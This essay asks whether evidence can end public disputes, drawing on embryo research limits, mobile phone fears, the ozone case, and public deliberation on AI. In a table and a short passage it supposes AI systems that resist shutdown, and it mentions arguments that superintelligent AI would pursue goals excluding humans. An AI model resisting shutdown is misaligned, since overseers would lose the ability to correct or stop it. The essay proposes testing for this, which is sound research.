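The first baby conceived in a laboratory was born in England in 1978, which raised the question of what scientists should be allowed to do with spare embryos. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise it. In its 1984 report, the committee wrote that any answer to "when does life begin?" mixes facts with moral judgements, even though it sounds like a question of fact. The committee instead asked how people ought to treat an embryo.

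A majority of Warnock's committee recommended allowing research on embryos under licence for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested seventeen days, because the nervous system begins to develop around then. Biologists could establish when these changes happen, but not which of them matters. The committee thought that any limit had to be a precise number of days, so that the law would be clear and the public reassured. Three of its sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research.

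Parliament took six more years to decide. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by the Ulster Unionist politician Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Opposition had fallen by only 45 votes while support had grown by almost 300, so most of the new support probably came from members who had not voted in 1985. Between the votes, scientists and the families of people with inherited diseases had campaigned hard. Days before the 1990 vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid a disease that affects boys.

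That result was good evidence that the research could help people, but it gave the 193 opponents no reason to change their minds if they thought an embryo was a person. Supporters of research also tried calling the embryo a "pre-embryo" for its first fourteen days. Critics replied that this decided a moral question by changing a name, much as Sydney's authorities had redefined sewage as a problem of unsightly beaches.

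The fourteen-day legal limit on embryo research ended the dispute for most practical purposes because both sides could see exactly what it allowed, and a public authority enforced it. It also did not restrict scientists at first, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for twelve to thirteen days and stopped because of the limit. In 2024 the British regulator recommended extending it to 28 days, which reopened the question. A legal limit on AI might likewise meet little resistance while developers are far below it and much more once it starts to restrict them.

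### Phones, masts and a worry that faded

In 1993 a Florida man said on American television that his wife's brain tumour had come from her mobile phone, and shares in phone companies fell. Over the next decade residents in many countries fought plans for phone masts near homes and schools. A phone held against the head usually exposes a person to far more radiation than a distant mast, yet many people who opposed masts carried phones, which they had chosen for themselves, unlike the masts. In Britain companies could put up masts of less than fifteen metres without full planning permission, so objections about procedure had some basis.

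A British expert group under the biologist William Stewart reported on mobile phones and health in 2000. It found no evidence of harm to the general public below the official exposure limits, but thought the gaps in knowledge justified precaution. It advised against unnecessary calls by children and recommended requiring full planning permission for all masts. Such precautions can themselves cause alarm. In experiments that Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz published in 2005, people who read about precautionary measures against electromagnetic fields tended to see the fields as riskier.

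Research on whether mobile phones cause brain cancer took decades and was hard to interpret. The Interphone study of 2010 compared brain tumour patients with healthy people in thirteen countries. Regular phone users had 19% lower odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour, than other people, but the tenth of users with the most hours of calls had 40% higher odds. Few people believe that phones protect the brain, so the lower odds suggest that the study was biased, perhaps because healthy people without phones were less willing to take part. Bias could also explain the higher odds among the heaviest users. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radiation from phones as "possibly carcinogenic", a category that also includes some pickled vegetables. A 2024 review of 63 studies for the WHO found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

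Most people had made up their minds long before that review. By the mid-2000s Britain had about as many mobile subscriptions as people, and phones had become hard to live without. In 2010 nearly half of Europeans still told pollsters they were concerned about the health effects of electromagnetic fields, but few acted on it. The evidence probably helped, because it showed no sign of the epidemic of tumours that campaigners had predicted. But the worry persisted, and in spring 2020 arsonists attacked dozens of British masts after rumours that 5G, the newest network, had caused Covid-19.

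People got used to cigarettes and leaded petrol, so fading worry is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Worry about AI also looks unlikely to fade soon, since young Americans use chatbots a great deal and their concern has risen.

### Can more science make a dispute worse?

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research often intensifies disputes. Nature is so complicated that each side can find respectable facts to support what it already wants, and specialists in different fields study different parts of it, so more research gives everyone more to quote. Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity". He thought people should argue openly about their values and choose goals politically, then use science to help reach them. He pointed to the American presidential election of 2000, when the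 count in Florida was almost a tie. Experts could have argued for years about errors in counting ballots, but courts and officials settled the matter.

A Scholars Strategy Network brief argues that scientific debates can hide disagreements about capitalism or how society should deal with risk. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends finding out what the parties to the GM food dispute care about, then designing compromises around that.

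The Sydney dispute fits Sarewitz's account in part, because each side could cite a real study. Officials there relied on a 1959 British study of 43 beaches, which found that bathing in sewage-polluted water carried a negligible risk. Its researchers counted a case of typhoid or paratyphoid fever only if they could tie it to polluted water and rule out other explanations, and they ignored stomach upsets. American researchers compared swimmers with a control group and found a significant risk of illness even in mildly polluted water.

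But the studies were not equally good. A method that ignores the most common illnesses, and counts a rare one only when the evidence is close to proof, will find little harm even if the water is unsafe. Sarewitz's argument is strongest where rival studies are about equally sound and answer different questions. When one study is plainly weaker, the remedy is to point that out, and a better study can help. Industries have also paid for research to keep a question open, as tobacco companies did for decades, and more honest science is a reasonable response.

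In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke argued that information can decide a question only when people share the relevant values and the uncertainty is low. If a group of people learn that a tornado is approaching, a weather report will probably settle whether they go to the basement, because they all want to survive. If the same group has to decide whether abortion should be legal, no report will settle it.

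The dispute over extinction from AI meets one of these conditions, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive. But the uncertainty is enormous. People disagree about whether the danger exists at all, and guarding against it could mean giving up new medicines for ten years. The dispute over AI companions is closer to the one over abortion, because it depends more on values.

### When evidence did end a dispute

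The best counterexample to Sarewitz's argument is the dispute over the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Over the next ten years the calculations changed repeatedly and the industry resisted further limits. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production.

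DuPont still held out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the populated northern hemisphere and that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic losses. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

Evidence was only part of the reason DuPont changed its mind. The company was developing substitutes it could expect to sell, and the treaty had already shrunk the market for the old gases. Yet the timing is hard to explain without the panel's report. It also matters that DuPont had said years earlier what would change its mind, even if it then took a great deal of evidence to do so.

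Sarewitz and Pielke could reply that evidence settled the ozone dispute because the parties already shared the relevant values, since nobody wanted more skin cancer. This reply risks making their view impossible to refute, because people could say the same of any dispute that evidence ended. In 1980 an observer might well have called the fight over CFCs a conflict between industry and environmentalists that no measurement could resolve. To avoid judging this in hindsight, one has to ask the parties beforehand which findings would change their position, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with forecasters.

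### Matching the remedy to the premise

Koçak and colleagues suggest that each type of premise needs its own remedy. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Type of premise | What can help | Example from the AI dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | Collecting data | Auditors send matched applications to a hiring program |
| Forecasts | Waiting, and updating as results arrive | Economists record what they expect of employment in 2030, and check |
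| Causes | Research, and tests that could prove a side wrong | Engineers test whether a training method makes systems resist shutdown |
| Definitions | Translating between two uses of a word | Both sides say what would count as loss of control |
| Values | Reframing, bargaining and negotiation | Parents, schools and companies agree on limits for children's chatbots |

Tests could help assess some of the arguments that Koçak's team collected from a podcast. A common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals with no place for humans. One optimistic reply was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is a product of human design, not evolution. Engineers can test today's systems for behaviour that looks like such drives. Finding that a system resisted shutdown under many conditions would weaken the optimistic reply more than finding no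 resistance would support it, because a more capable system might behave differently.

Definitions need care, because wording that everyone accepts may hide a dispute over values. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that people who work on AI policy choose words such as "safety" and "responsibility" because nobody objects to them. Talk of keeping powerful AI from controlling society then sounds neutral, while talk of how AI companies might control society sounds political. This point about vocabulary doesn't depend on Salvaggio's doubt that such AI is coming, or on his low opinion of current systems, which has aged badly.

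Remedies also have to come in time. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes that are now mainly about forecasts and causes may become conflicts over identity and values. For example, someone who would have accepted a test result in 2024 may reject it once their party has taken a side.

### What people have tried on AI

Citizens' juries have dealt with narrow questions about AI fairly well. In 2019 two British juries, 36 people in all, spent five days each considering whether accuracy or explanation matters more when an AI system cannot provide both. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. The jurors could weigh accuracy against explanation because the organisers had specified the facts in each example, which nobody can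 do for the risk of extinction.

Taiwan has turned advice from a group of ordinary people into law. In March 2024, after AI-generated celebrities had appeared in fraudulent advertisements, the government invited people at random, and about 450 discussed remedies online in small groups. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85% supported the resulting proposals. That summer, the legislature passed a law making platforms more responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Hardly anybody defends fraud, so the participants only had to agree on how to stop it.

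Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most accepted that a chatbot might draw on past conversations or act like a human, as long as it told users. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. In both exercises the company chose the subject and did not ask the public whether to build the systems at all.

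Stanford's deliberative poll can measure changes of view by asking participants the same questions before and after they read balanced material and talk in small groups. Its best-known American results come from a 2019 poll on politics in general, for which about 520 voters spent a long weekend in Texas. Support among Republican participants for deporting all undocumented immigrants fell from 79% to 40%. A deliberative poll on whether to pause AI development, with a comparison group that did not take part, would show whether ordinary people change their views as much on AI. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration changed theirs far less, but the sceptics among them had already heard many arguments that most randomly chosen citizens have not.

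Opponents have also designed tests together. In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence, bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on what AI will be able to do. They listed ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing long programs without bugs and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

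The bet between Marcus and Brundage could settle how capable AI is in 2027, but not whether capable AI is dangerous. Even the question of capability may not have an obvious answer, because people can disagree about which discoveries deserve a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage left that decision to a panel of judges.
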